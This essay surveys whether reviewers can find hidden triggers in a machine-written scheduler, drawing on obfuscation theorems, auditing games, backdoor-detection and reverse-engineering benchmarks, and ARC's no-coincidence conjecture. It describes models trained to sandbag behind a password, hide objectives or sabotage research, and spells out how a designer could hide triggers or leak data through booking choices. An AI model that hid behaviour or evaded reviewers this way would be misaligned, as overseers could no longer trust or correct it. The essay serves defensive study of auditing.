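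A second, more restrictive theorem in the same paper covers small programs that look things up in a large database kept outside the obfuscated code. Under the same hardness assumption, no obfuscator can achieve iO for all such programs while keeping its output polynomial in the size of the small program, even if the obfuscator can read the whole database. A designer might want to obfuscate only the scheduler's controller and leave the network's weights outside as a readable table. The theorem means no general method can guarantee iO for this arrangement, though iO may still be possible for a particular controller.

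### What the costs and failures imply

| Approach | Security basis | Cost | Largest program obfuscated | Known breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iO with proofs from near-standard assumptions | Mostly well-studied problems | More than $10^{20}$ steps for $\lambda = 100$ | None of practical use | Quantum computers would break versions that use pairings |
| Multilinear-map prototypes, 2014–2017 | Multilinear maps | 11.6 GB and 23.5 minutes for an AND of 32 bits; 9 TB and 23 days for the largest program | Pattern matcher for 20 hexadecimal digits, with 100 states | Attacks on many of the maps |
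| Diamond iO | LWE, evasive LWE, all-product LWE and an idealized hash function | More than $10^{24}$ seconds per run, inferred from the 2026 estimates | Partial prototype with a few input bits | Attacks on a related version of evasive LWE, with repairs proposed |
| White-box ECDSA, 2021 | No proof | At most 20 MB and 3 seconds | One signing program | All 97 submissions |
| Local mixing | New assumption about random circuits, and untested candidates | A polynomial factor per gate | Small worked examples | Attackers eventually broke earlier tools based on local changes |

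The WhibOx results are strong evidence against trusting a white-box ECDSA program, but weaker evidence about whether a designer can hide a trigger. ECDSA keys are unusually easy to extract, because a slight pattern in $k$ is enough to reveal them, and the contest's limits on size and speed ruled out protections that would have made the programs much larger or slower. In the 2019 contest, where the task was to hide a key for the AES cipher, some programs survived every attack. None of these contests tested whether someone could find an input on which a program misbehaves.

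A designer who wants to hide only the trigger doesn't need general-purpose obfuscation, because a hashed check does this in a few lines of code. The costs in the table matter when the designer also wants to hide that the check exists. For now, they make this impractical. They also make it easy to detect, because a reviewer who expects 200 lines of code would notice a file of several terabytes.

That protection depends on currently known methods. Diamond iO is slow mostly because of decryption, and nobody has proved that decryption has to be so slow. A more capable designer, human or AI, could find a faster method without contradicting any of the results above. The designer could also use a scheme with no public proof or track record, if they were confident that the reviewer couldn't break it in the time available.

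## Experiments with people and AI systems that search for hidden behavior

A designer who uses a scheme with no security proof is relying on reviewers not to find the hidden behavior in a few hours or days. Researchers have measured what reviewers can find by planting hidden behavior in models, programs and research projects and asking people or AI systems to look for it.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and other teams examine the model without knowing what that objective or habit is. These auditors have to work out what is wrong with the whole model, whereas the formal detection game concerns one suspicious input.

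In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the automated grader that scores a model's answers during training. They then trained it not to reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. That team also lacked the model's weights, so the comparison can't show how much the weights alone would have helped.

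The theorems about black-box and white-box access don't cover this advantage, because they concern the finished program and not the data used to make it. Kaneko's result on poisoned training data suggests that the advantage arises because a defender can learn a rule from the same examples the model learned it from. A reviewer who receives only the scheduler's prose, controller and weights doesn't have those examples.

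Anthropic later gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a network's internal numbers into concepts. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, but pooling the findings of many parallel copies raised the rate to 42%. Both the data search and the interpretability tools were key to its success. The agent may succeed less often on a new case, because Anthropic also used this test while developing it.

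Comparing tools requires more than one model, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

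With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many text fragments for the model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's internal numbers did worse. One, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the altered model's answers often described faults it didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

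In theory, white-box access can't hurt, since an investigator can ignore whatever doesn't help. But this agent had a limited budget and sometimes used it on noise, so the result reflects current tools and a fairly weak investigator more than how much can be learned from the weights. White-box tools did help on some models. For one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, an interpretability tool raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16, although two of the black-box tools reached 15.

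The designer's training method affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models were trained on demonstrations of the behavior and then with a method that penalized confessions. Every model in the set had a hidden behavior, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate.

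False alarms accounted for many of the auditors' errors in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which deliberately did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors first spent 160 person-hours on the models without being able to train them. They classified only one correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and accusing all three honest ones. The opposing team had given the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which set off some of the detectors. After another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin flips would average.

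Training did expose a model they had missed. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both underperforming models to full strength. This sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing the hidden behavior than at detecting it, as were the cleaning methods of Goldwasser and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that underperform for their own reasons may be harder to restore than models with a trained-in password.

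Auditors do much better when the model doesn't conceal its behavior. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues gave a researcher five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and the researcher used its reports and transcripts to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor's own summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of results. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

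Scores can also change greatly with the material the auditor is given. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used an automated auditor to measure how often coding agents cheat on impossible tasks. In one pairing of auditor and agent, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale when the auditor received records of the agent's behavior on a related test. A short description of that test, without the records, produced most of this increase. In another pairing, giving the auditor an unrelated codebase for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. A low score may therefore mean only that the auditor wrote unsuitable test scenarios.

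### Finding the trigger in a backdoored model

In 2026 Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred language models with backdoors and compared methods for finding the triggers. One kind of backdoor, for example, made a model that normally refuses harmful requests comply when the prompt contained a particular word. The defender had the weights and knew what the backdoor was for, but had no training data.

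The simplest method tries words and word fragments one at a time. When the planted trigger was a single word or fragment, a scan of about 12,000 usually ranked it near the top. But many other words also made the models comply, because the training had weakened their refusals in general. Two methods that build a prompt step by step to produce the bad behavior had the same problem, and found many prompts that worked but never the planted trigger. The best method measured how sharply each word disturbed the weights responsible for refusing, and it recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

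That figure measures success at finding triggers, not at telling backdoored models from clean ones. Hughes and colleagues found it easy to see that something was odd about their models, because the models were unusually easy to manipulate and their scores on one truthfulness test had shifted by up to ten points. The researchers expect a competent attacker to avoid such side effects.

They also argue that a defender has to know what the backdoor is for, because any language model changes its behavior in response to countless phrases, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, and nothing in the mechanism distinguishes a malicious one. This seems right for a search with no target. The scheduler's reviewer can list some outcomes to look for, such as a reply that reveals a private calendar entry to the wrong person, but will probably not think of every harmful one.

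### Reading compiled and obfuscated code

Software often reaches a reviewer in compiled form, as machine instructions without the names, comments and structure of the programmer's code. Reverse engineers try to work out what the program does from these instructions. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models two small compiled programs that 48 people had already analyzed in an earlier study. Neither the people nor the models could run the programs. Graders awarded up to seven points for understanding each program.

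| Readers | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

These three models matched the best people and took about 11 minutes per program, compared with 75 and 47 minutes for the people. The other six models were less consistent, and some of the weakest read very little of the code before writing confident, made-up reports. The strong models loaded large parts of the program into memory at once, which gets harder as programs grow. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, 2% to 39%, depending on the type, were too large for a model that can hold a million tokens (word fragments).

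Results for larger collections of code are worse. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested methods that use language models to turn compiled programs back into source code, on 45,000 samples. The methods did worse when the compiler had optimized heavily for speed or size, and much worse on languages other than C. A model can also write clean, readable source code that behaves slightly differently from the program it is supposed to represent. If the difference is in the hidden behavior, a reviewer won't find that behavior by reading the recovered source.

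Obfuscation makes the task harder but not impossible. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) reports that models were consistently worse at predicting the output of Java programs after ordinary obfuscation, such as renaming variables, adding useless code and scrambling the order of execution. In *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), a specialized model did best at the lightest level of obfuscation, scoring 78% for preserving a program's meaning in readable code. General reasoning models' scores fell less as the obfuscation got heavier. In *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, Feng and Saha (2025) improved results for all three of their models by also training them on the output of symbolic execution, which works out the input conditions that lead to each path through a program.

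Scores of this kind are hard to compare. *REFORGE* (2026) points out that most evaluations of models on compiled code don't disclose how many functions the researchers could grade, so a high score may partly reflect which functions those were.

### Planted flaws and false alarms

Explaining a program is easier than finding a few bad lines among thousands of functions. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to open-source network programs, compiled the programs and asked AI agents to identify the function responsible. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. On clean programs, the models falsely reported a problem 28% of the time.

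The backdoors were simple, and a skilled person could spot them fairly easily. In one failure, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and the system command it ran, but treated this as a normal feature of the program. It never checked where the command came from, which was a message any outsider could send.

The results also depend on how much computation a model uses. In a later table, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, GPT-5.2-Codex found 9% of the backdoors at its default setting and 46% at its highest effort setting, where it raised no false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49%, with false alarms on 17% of clean programs. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so the zero false-alarm rate is based on few clean programs. The newest models in the table date from early 2026, and models released since would probably do better on the same tasks.

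Agreement among many AI reviewers does not reliably prevent false alarms. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some instructed to look for objections, unanimously agreed that the OpenSSL encryption library had a certain flaw, but one actual test showed that the flaw did not exist.

Some detectors run the program instead of reading its code. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) present Lily, a tool that compares a new version of a program with the previous one. Lily generates inputs for ten minutes and records which operating system services the program uses on each input, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input leads to a combination of services that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't use on the same input.

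Lily detected 90% of backdoors in individual code changes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and 83% in full releases, with a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. If one release in 1,000 had a backdoor, checking full releases would produce about 52 false alarms for every backdoor found. The tool also has to generate an input that triggers the backdoor. It could feasibly do this for a backdoor like the one attackers put into the file server vsFTPd in 2011, which opened for a two-character username. But ten minutes of generated inputs would almost certainly not trigger a backdoor that uses a hash to check for a random 128-bit string. Lily also has no earlier version to compare against when a designer submits something entirely new.

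### Human reviewers

Programming contests have shown that innocent-looking code can carry hidden behavior. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch sabotage when they have the complete record of a project. One researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. The flaws could be in the code, the experimental design or the final report, so the task was broader than ordinary code review.

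Twenty-five auditors performed 104 audits, with 90 minutes of working time for each. They had the code, the logs and two AI-written audits, and could rerun anything. In a random pair of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the auditor of the sabotaged project was more suspicious 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Flagging every project that its auditor thought at least 54% likely to be sabotaged would have caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones.

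Auditors fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have, and partly identified it in another 9%. Sixteen of the 33 flaws went entirely unidentified. Finding one serious flaw did not show that the rest of the project was sound. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but all five missed two others.

More reviewers would help, since different people found different flaws. With half credit for partial answers, a single audit scored 22% on average, and the best answers from two audits together scored 34%. Reaching the higher score would require someone to pick out the correct diagnoses, which auditors often listed beside wrong ones with little confidence in either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws without being able to run experiments, and its ranking of suspicious projects was right 73% of the time. With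 only ten underlying experiments, Shenoy and colleagues could not rule out that its lead over the human auditors was due to chance.

### Stronger designers and less suspicious reviewers

People, or AI systems no more capable than today's, planted the hidden behavior in all these experiments, often under rules that made it easier to find. For example, the models of Sheshadri and colleagues had received narrow extra training, which tends to leave recognizable traces in a network. A deceptive designer can also run the reviewer's likely tools on many versions and submit one that passes. Shenoy and colleagues found that auditors identified even fewer flaws when the saboteur could choose which experiments to attack, a hint of how much such choices matter.

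The reviewers also knew to look for hidden behavior. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors that half the projects were sabotaged. A reviewer who has approved 200 honest schedulers in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully, and none of these experiments measured the size of that effect.

None of the reviewers faced cryptographic obfuscation. The word-by-word scan works because a language model's vocabulary is small enough to search, and today's models can often understand code despite renamed variables and scrambled control flow. Neither the scan nor this ability would help anyone find the trigger of a well-made hashed check or notice a check hidden by indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

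## What reviewers of a machine-written agent specification can demand

The people and AI systems in those experiments had to examine whatever the researchers gave them. Someone who decides whether an office may use the scheduler can also set conditions on what the designer submits. How much this helps depends on whether the conditions apply to the prose, the controller or the network.

### The scheduler part by part

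The theorems on obfuscation concern programs that compute an exact function, so they don't apply to the page of prose. The page can be false or leave things out, but it can't make the scheduler do anything as long as only people read it. If the controller also passes the page to the network as instructions, an odd phrase in it could trigger a backdoor in the weights. The reviewer can have someone else reword the page, which would probably remove any trigger that depends on exact words.

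The controller is a program, so the theorems apply. The proof that virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation is impossible in general doesn't help the reviewer, because other results, on password checks and compute-and-compare programs, let a designer hide a trigger. The reviewer can still see that the program has a check or opaque block. Hiding even that takes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which at the overheads measured so far would turn 200 lines into terabytes. Readable code can still contain an ordinary-looking flaw, and human auditors often miss those.

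The network is the hardest part to review. Christiano and colleagues proved that a designer with iO could hide a trigger in a circuit from every efficient defender. ARC notes that circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, so the designer could also hide a trigger in the network's weights. Kaneko's result is more encouraging but helps little here, because the scheduler's designer supplies the finished weights and not just training data.

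### Refusing what nobody can read

The case against relying on inspection is fairly strong. Any format that can express all circuits can contain behavior that no efficient reviewer will find, and people struggle to read trained networks even when nobody has hidden anything in them.

Definitions of obfuscation cover only what someone can learn from the code in whatever form it comes, and don't include the option of rejecting it. A reviewer who receives an obfuscated controller can send it back and ask for a readable version, without having to work out whether the original contains a backdoor.

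Reviewers can reject every line whose purpose they can't establish. This rule works well for code because an honest designer loses little by writing readable code. Under it, reviewers would reject a hashed trigger check even if nobody can find the input that triggers it.

The rule needs care, because legitimate programs use hashes too. Suppose an administrator can cancel all of a day's meetings by sending a password. The controller hashes the password and compares the result with a stored value, as a backdoor would. The reviewer can distinguish the two only by checking what the program does after a match and whether the prose mentions the feature. Banning hashes would be too strict, but the reviewer can insist that the designer explain each one.

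The same rule would require the reviewer to reject every network, because nobody can supply a readable version of several billion weights. The office would be left with a scheduler that can't interpret an email. A softer rule would reject only networks that look suspicious, but it fails when concealment looks like ordinary complexity. With the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, any efficient test would reject backdoored networks and those without backdoors about equally often.

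A reviewer's right to reject a specification is useful only if honest designers can supply something that dishonest ones can't. The reviewer could ask for a restricted format, a rewrite by someone else, a record of the design process, or an explanation of why the design is safe.

### A restricted format

Suppose the office accepts only controllers written as decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves. The reviewer can read the leaves to list everything the controller might do, and read the path to each leaf to see which requests lead there. A designer can still make the tree react to a single 128-bit string, but the tree is too small to compute a hash, so it has to test all 128 bits along one path, where anyone can read them.

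A slightly more permissive format can lose this protection, such as one that also allows rules of the form "do this if all of the following conditions hold", where each condition involves only five bits of the request. Each condition is easy to understand. But some of the local pseudorandom generators that cryptographers use to build iO compute each output bit from only five bits of the seed. A designer can pick a random trigger, run such a generator on it, and write one condition for each output bit. Finding a request that meets all the conditions then means inverting the generator.

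The reviewer can't tell whether the rule will ever apply. If the designer had written the conditions from random bits instead of the generator's output, almost certainly no request would satisfy them all, and nobody can efficiently tell the two apart. A useful format therefore has to limit how conditions combine as well as how complicated each one is. The reviewer can still reject a list of thousands of conditions that serve no stated purpose.

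A network that reads emails can't be as simple as a small decision tree, but the office can restrict what the network's output can do. The controller might accept only a room, a time and a list of employees from the network, and send nothing except booking notices to those employees. The network then couldn't mail a calendar to an outside address, whatever its weights, and the reviewer can confirm this by inspecting only the controller.

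A backdoored network could still abuse the choices it is allowed to make. It could refuse someone the boardroom, or leak information through legitimate bookings. If eight times suit everyone equally well, the network's choice among them can carry three bits to an accomplice who sees the calendar. Over 250 bookings, that is 750 bits, enough for 150 letters of text. The controller can close this channel by choosing at random among equally good times, but it then has to work out for itself which times are equally good.

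### A rewrite by someone else

Rewriting a program so that it does exactly what it did before preserves any backdoor trigger, even if the code becomes cleaner. The rewriter therefore has to work from the written description of the program's behavior and never see the original code. A programmer, or an AI system unrelated to the designer, could write a new 200-line controller from the one-page description in a day or so. The new controller won't contain a backdoor that the description leaves out, though its author could add one of their own.

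This works only if the prose is complete. The description "books rooms", for example, omits what happens when two directors want the boardroom at nine. The new controller will differ from the old one in many harmless ways, and the reviewer may be tempted to keep the original and use the rewrite only to check it.

No known method can efficiently check, in general, whether the rewrite behaves the same as the original. *StoqMA meets distribution testing* (2020) proves that checking whether two reversible circuits without random bits agree on every input is coNP-complete. (A circuit is reversible if every gate can be undone.) One differing input is enough to show that the circuits are not equivalent, but showing that they are requires ruling out every possible difference, and nobody knows a short general way to do that. Random tests will find common differences but miss a rare trigger. It is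 safer to run the rewrite and discard the original, although this loses any good ideas in the original that the prose doesn't describe.

Rewriting the network means training a new one. If the trainer collects fresh requests and correct answers, the designer's backdoor can't get into the new network. But retraining may take as many resources as the original training, and it may not remove a fault that ordinary training produced.

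### The record of how the design was made

A defender who had the attacker's secret key would easily win the detection game of Christiano and colleagues. ARC suggests studying a version in which the defender sees all of the attacker's computations. A reviewer of a machine-written specification can ask for similar access to the computations that produced it.

The reviewer of an obfuscated controller can demand the source code, the obfuscator and the random numbers the obfuscator used. The reviewer then runs the obfuscator again and compares the result with the submitted file, bit by bit. If they match, and the obfuscator preserves every program's function, the source code does exactly what the submitted file does, so the reviewer can read the source instead. This doesn't require trusting the designer, because source code that behaved differently would produce a different file.

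The same check works for a network if the designer hands over the training data, the training program and the random numbers. But the reviewer has to repeat the whole training run on equipment that reproduces every calculation exactly. Spot checks take less computation but are weak. If training took 100,000 steps and the designer tampered with one, a reviewer who repeats 1,000 randomly chosen steps has a 1% chance of catching it.

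Reviewers should also check the random numbers, because a designer could choose ones that only look random and contain a key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues made one of their undetectable backdoors by modifying a training method that builds a network out of random features. A reviewer who ran the standard method with their own random numbers would get a network without the backdoor.

A complete record can rule out a planted key, but it doesn't show what the network has learned. If a network learns to misbehave through ordinary training, every step in the record may look normal. The record is still useful as evidence, as training data was in the auditing games, but someone has to use it to work out what the network does.

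### An explanation supplied with the design

The reviewer could require the designer to explain why a design is safe, and reject any design that comes without an explanation. For a small controller, the explanation might be a machine-checkable proof, but a large network may have no short proof of the property the reviewer cares about. If designs made in good faith often have no explanation, the demand is useless because it would exclude them too.

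The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a relevant conjecture, based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of $\pi$ instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states this idea precisely for reversible circuits with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

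For $n = 10$, the circuit has 30 bits. An input that ends in ten zeros can have anything in its first 20 bits, so there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ such inputs. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random permutation, each of the corresponding outputs ends in ten zeros with probability $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024. On average, 1,024 inputs would therefore spoil the coincidence. The chance that none of them does is about

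$$\left(1 - 2^{-10}\right)^{2^{20}} \approx e^{-2^{20}/2^{10}} = e^{-1024} \approx 10^{-445}.$$

The same calculation for any $n$ gives $e^{-2^n}$.

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. A circuit could also have the property by luck. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, where each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. For $n = 10$, there are about $10^{7848}$ ways to draw such a circuit, so a great many would have the property by luck, even though the chance for any one circuit is tiny. As $n$ grows, that chance shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows. For $n = 17$, there are about $10^{41{,}800}$ ways and the chance is about $10^{-56{,}900}$, so a circuit of this size that has the property almost certainly has it for a reason.

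The conjecture is that such reasons are always short and easy to check. More exactly, there is an efficient verifier that receives a circuit and a proposed explanation, written as a string of bits, such that:

- For every circuit with the property, the verifier accepts some explanation whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, the verifier accepts no explanation at all.

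ARC chose the property so that the verifier can't succeed just by testing. An earlier version concerned ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could have handled that by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without needing an explanation.

### What an accepted explanation is worth

A construction in the same post connects the conjecture to the reviewer's problem. Let $L(x)$ be 1 if the scheduler leaks a calendar in response to the request $x$, and 0 otherwise. Define a reversible function on three $n$-bit strings by

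$$F(x, y, z) = \begin{cases} (x, y, z) & \text{if } L(x) = 1 \\ (x, y, \bar z) & \text{if } L(x) = 0, \end{cases}$$

where $\bar z$ is $z$ with every bit flipped. If the input ends in $n$ zeros, the output does too exactly when $L(x) = 1$. So $F$ has ARC's property exactly when the scheduler never leaks, and an explanation for $F$ would be an explanation of the scheduler's safety.

It would not be a proof, because the verifier may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. If the verifier never did, NP would equal coNP, meaning that whenever no input has some easily recognized flaw, there would be a short proof that none does. Most complexity theorists doubt this, so the conjecture allows these mistakes.

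Some circuits, for example, leave the first $n$ bits unchanged and scramble the other $2n$. For these, the estimate used above predicts an average of one spoiling input per circuit, so about 37% have the property by chance. The verifier has to accept all of that 37%. The only argument in their favor may be that the first $n$ bits stay unchanged, which is also true of the other 63%, so the verifier would probably accept those too.

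This matters more to a reviewer than to a mathematician, because the 99% guarantee is for random circuits and a designer doesn't submit a random circuit. Unless NP equals coNP, some schedulers that leak must have explanations that the verifier accepts. If the conjecture is true, it is reasonable to demand an explanation, because an honest designer could provide one, but a dishonest designer might sometimes be able to provide one too.

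The conjecture also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the explanation. If a designer obfuscates a clean scheduler with iO, a short explanation exists, consisting of the source code, the random numbers the obfuscator used, and the reason the source is safe. A verifier can confirm it by rerunning the obfuscator. But a reviewer who has only the finished program would have to undo the obfuscation to discover any of this. An older Alignment Research Center post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, describes finding explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plans.

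### Where the conjecture stands

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture since ARC formulated it in 2023. The conjecture is true if NP equals coNP, so refuting it would be a major result: it would prove that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle the conjecture even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. Researchers might still find a verifier that works in practice.

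ARC has said that refuting the computational no-coincidence conjecture could lead it to give up its belief that neural networks are explainable, unless the conjecture failed for an uninteresting technical reason. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) take a similar view in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. On their reading, rare behavior leaves detectable structure if the conjecture is true, but if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

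Their own contribution is a step from circuits towards networks. They show that very wide networks with random weights behave like random functions only if the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh, a common choice, meets both conditions. ReLU, another common choice, doesn't average zero, and as ReLU networks get deeper, their outputs on different inputs become more alike. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output fixes this.

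Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, where the coincidence is that no input made up of 1s and −1s gives only negative outputs. This version needs a repair because the property is too common. Each of the $2^n$ inputs gives only negative outputs with probability $2^{-n}$, so on average one input does, and by the usual estimate about 37% of random networks have no such input. No verifier could accept all of those networks and still reject 99% of random networks. The property would be rare if it involved only half of the outputs.

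### Recording structure while the network trains

If a finished network can hide its structure, someone could write the structure down as training creates it. This is the plan in Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which the ARC researcher Michael Winer published in June 2026 as his own view of the agenda. It has four steps:

1. Monitor training and identify each piece of structure as it enters the weights.
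2. Turn these findings into advice for an estimator, a procedure that predicts the network's behavior from its weights.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the network will meet, to estimate how often it will cause a catastrophe.
4. Train the network further until this estimate is acceptably low.

Winer's reason for the first step is that obfuscation could make analyzing the finished network hopeless. During training, every fact the network learns would also go into the advice. Suppose a network learns that a certain chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. The estimator would then have this information too, even if no human did, and could recognize a plan that depends on it.

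The estimator has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes that untested behavior resembles tested behavior. Winer's example is the share of whole numbers up to $2^{30}$ that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 100 of these numbers at random and 60 have an even number of prime factors. Sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A mechanistic estimator initially assumes that even and odd are equally likely and that the result for one number gives no information about another. It corrects only for the 100 numbers it has checked, so its estimate moves from 50% to about 50.000001%. Likewise, a thousand good bookings would change its estimate only for those thousand bookings. A network therefore gains nothing under this kind of estimator by behaving well only when someone is testing it.

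If the assumptions behind an estimate are wrong, ARC expects there to be an explanation that someone can add as advice to correct it. The plan therefore depends on the informal idea behind the no-coincidence conjecture. It also depends on ARC's matching sampling principle, which is that some mechanistic estimator always performs at least as well as random sampling. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) introduced this principle.

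For multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, the researchers' estimator predicts the average output more efficiently than sampling does, at least for typical random weights. But the networks that matter are trained ones, which are full of structure. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it as advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

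It isn't clear what form the advice should take. Winer considers AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without training data. A short program and a random seed determine everything about it, but using them means repeating the whole training run. He suggests supplementing them with a series of longer programs that run faster, so that the estimator gets the structure without doing all the computation.

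In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the search for explanations can remain computationally feasible. He imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects these facts. A search that rewards deeper explanations might end up rediscovering gravity. It could use far more computation than the training itself and never reach the facts that reveal deception. But a search that accepts too many facts without explanation might accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as one of them. Matolcsi reports that his colleagues usually gave the full plan a 10–20% chance of success, and his own estimate was much lower.

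A member of ARC replied in 2026 that the plan no longer requires anyone to choose which facts deserve an explanation. For a network with a trillion weights, ARC now hopes for a single explanation of about the same size, which a computer learns alongside the network and then uses to answer typical questions about it. Only facts about the outside world, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", would go unexplained. This answers the objection about priorities but makes the plan more ambitious, and the member concedes that the difficulty has moved to the earlier steps. The member also says that a very specific question may need extra advice, about as long as the question. A reviewer who worries about one particular trigger might not be able to supply that advice.

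The most recent result contradicts ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimators can always beat sampling by a small but definite amount. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and they call it only a small negative update on ARC's agenda as a whole.

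That seems fair as a judgment of the principle, but the lost conjecture would have helped reviewers. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, and the researchers had hoped to use the strict advantage over sampling as a substitute that a computer could test. Without such a test, a reviewer who receives an estimator from an AI designer cannot automatically confirm that it is mechanistic and not just accurate on the cases somebody tried.

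Even if ARC's plan works, it won't help a reviewer who first sees the scheduler when the designer submits it. By then the training is over, and a record that only the designer kept may be false or incomplete. The office would have to set its conditions before the work begins, and have someone other than the designer watch the training.
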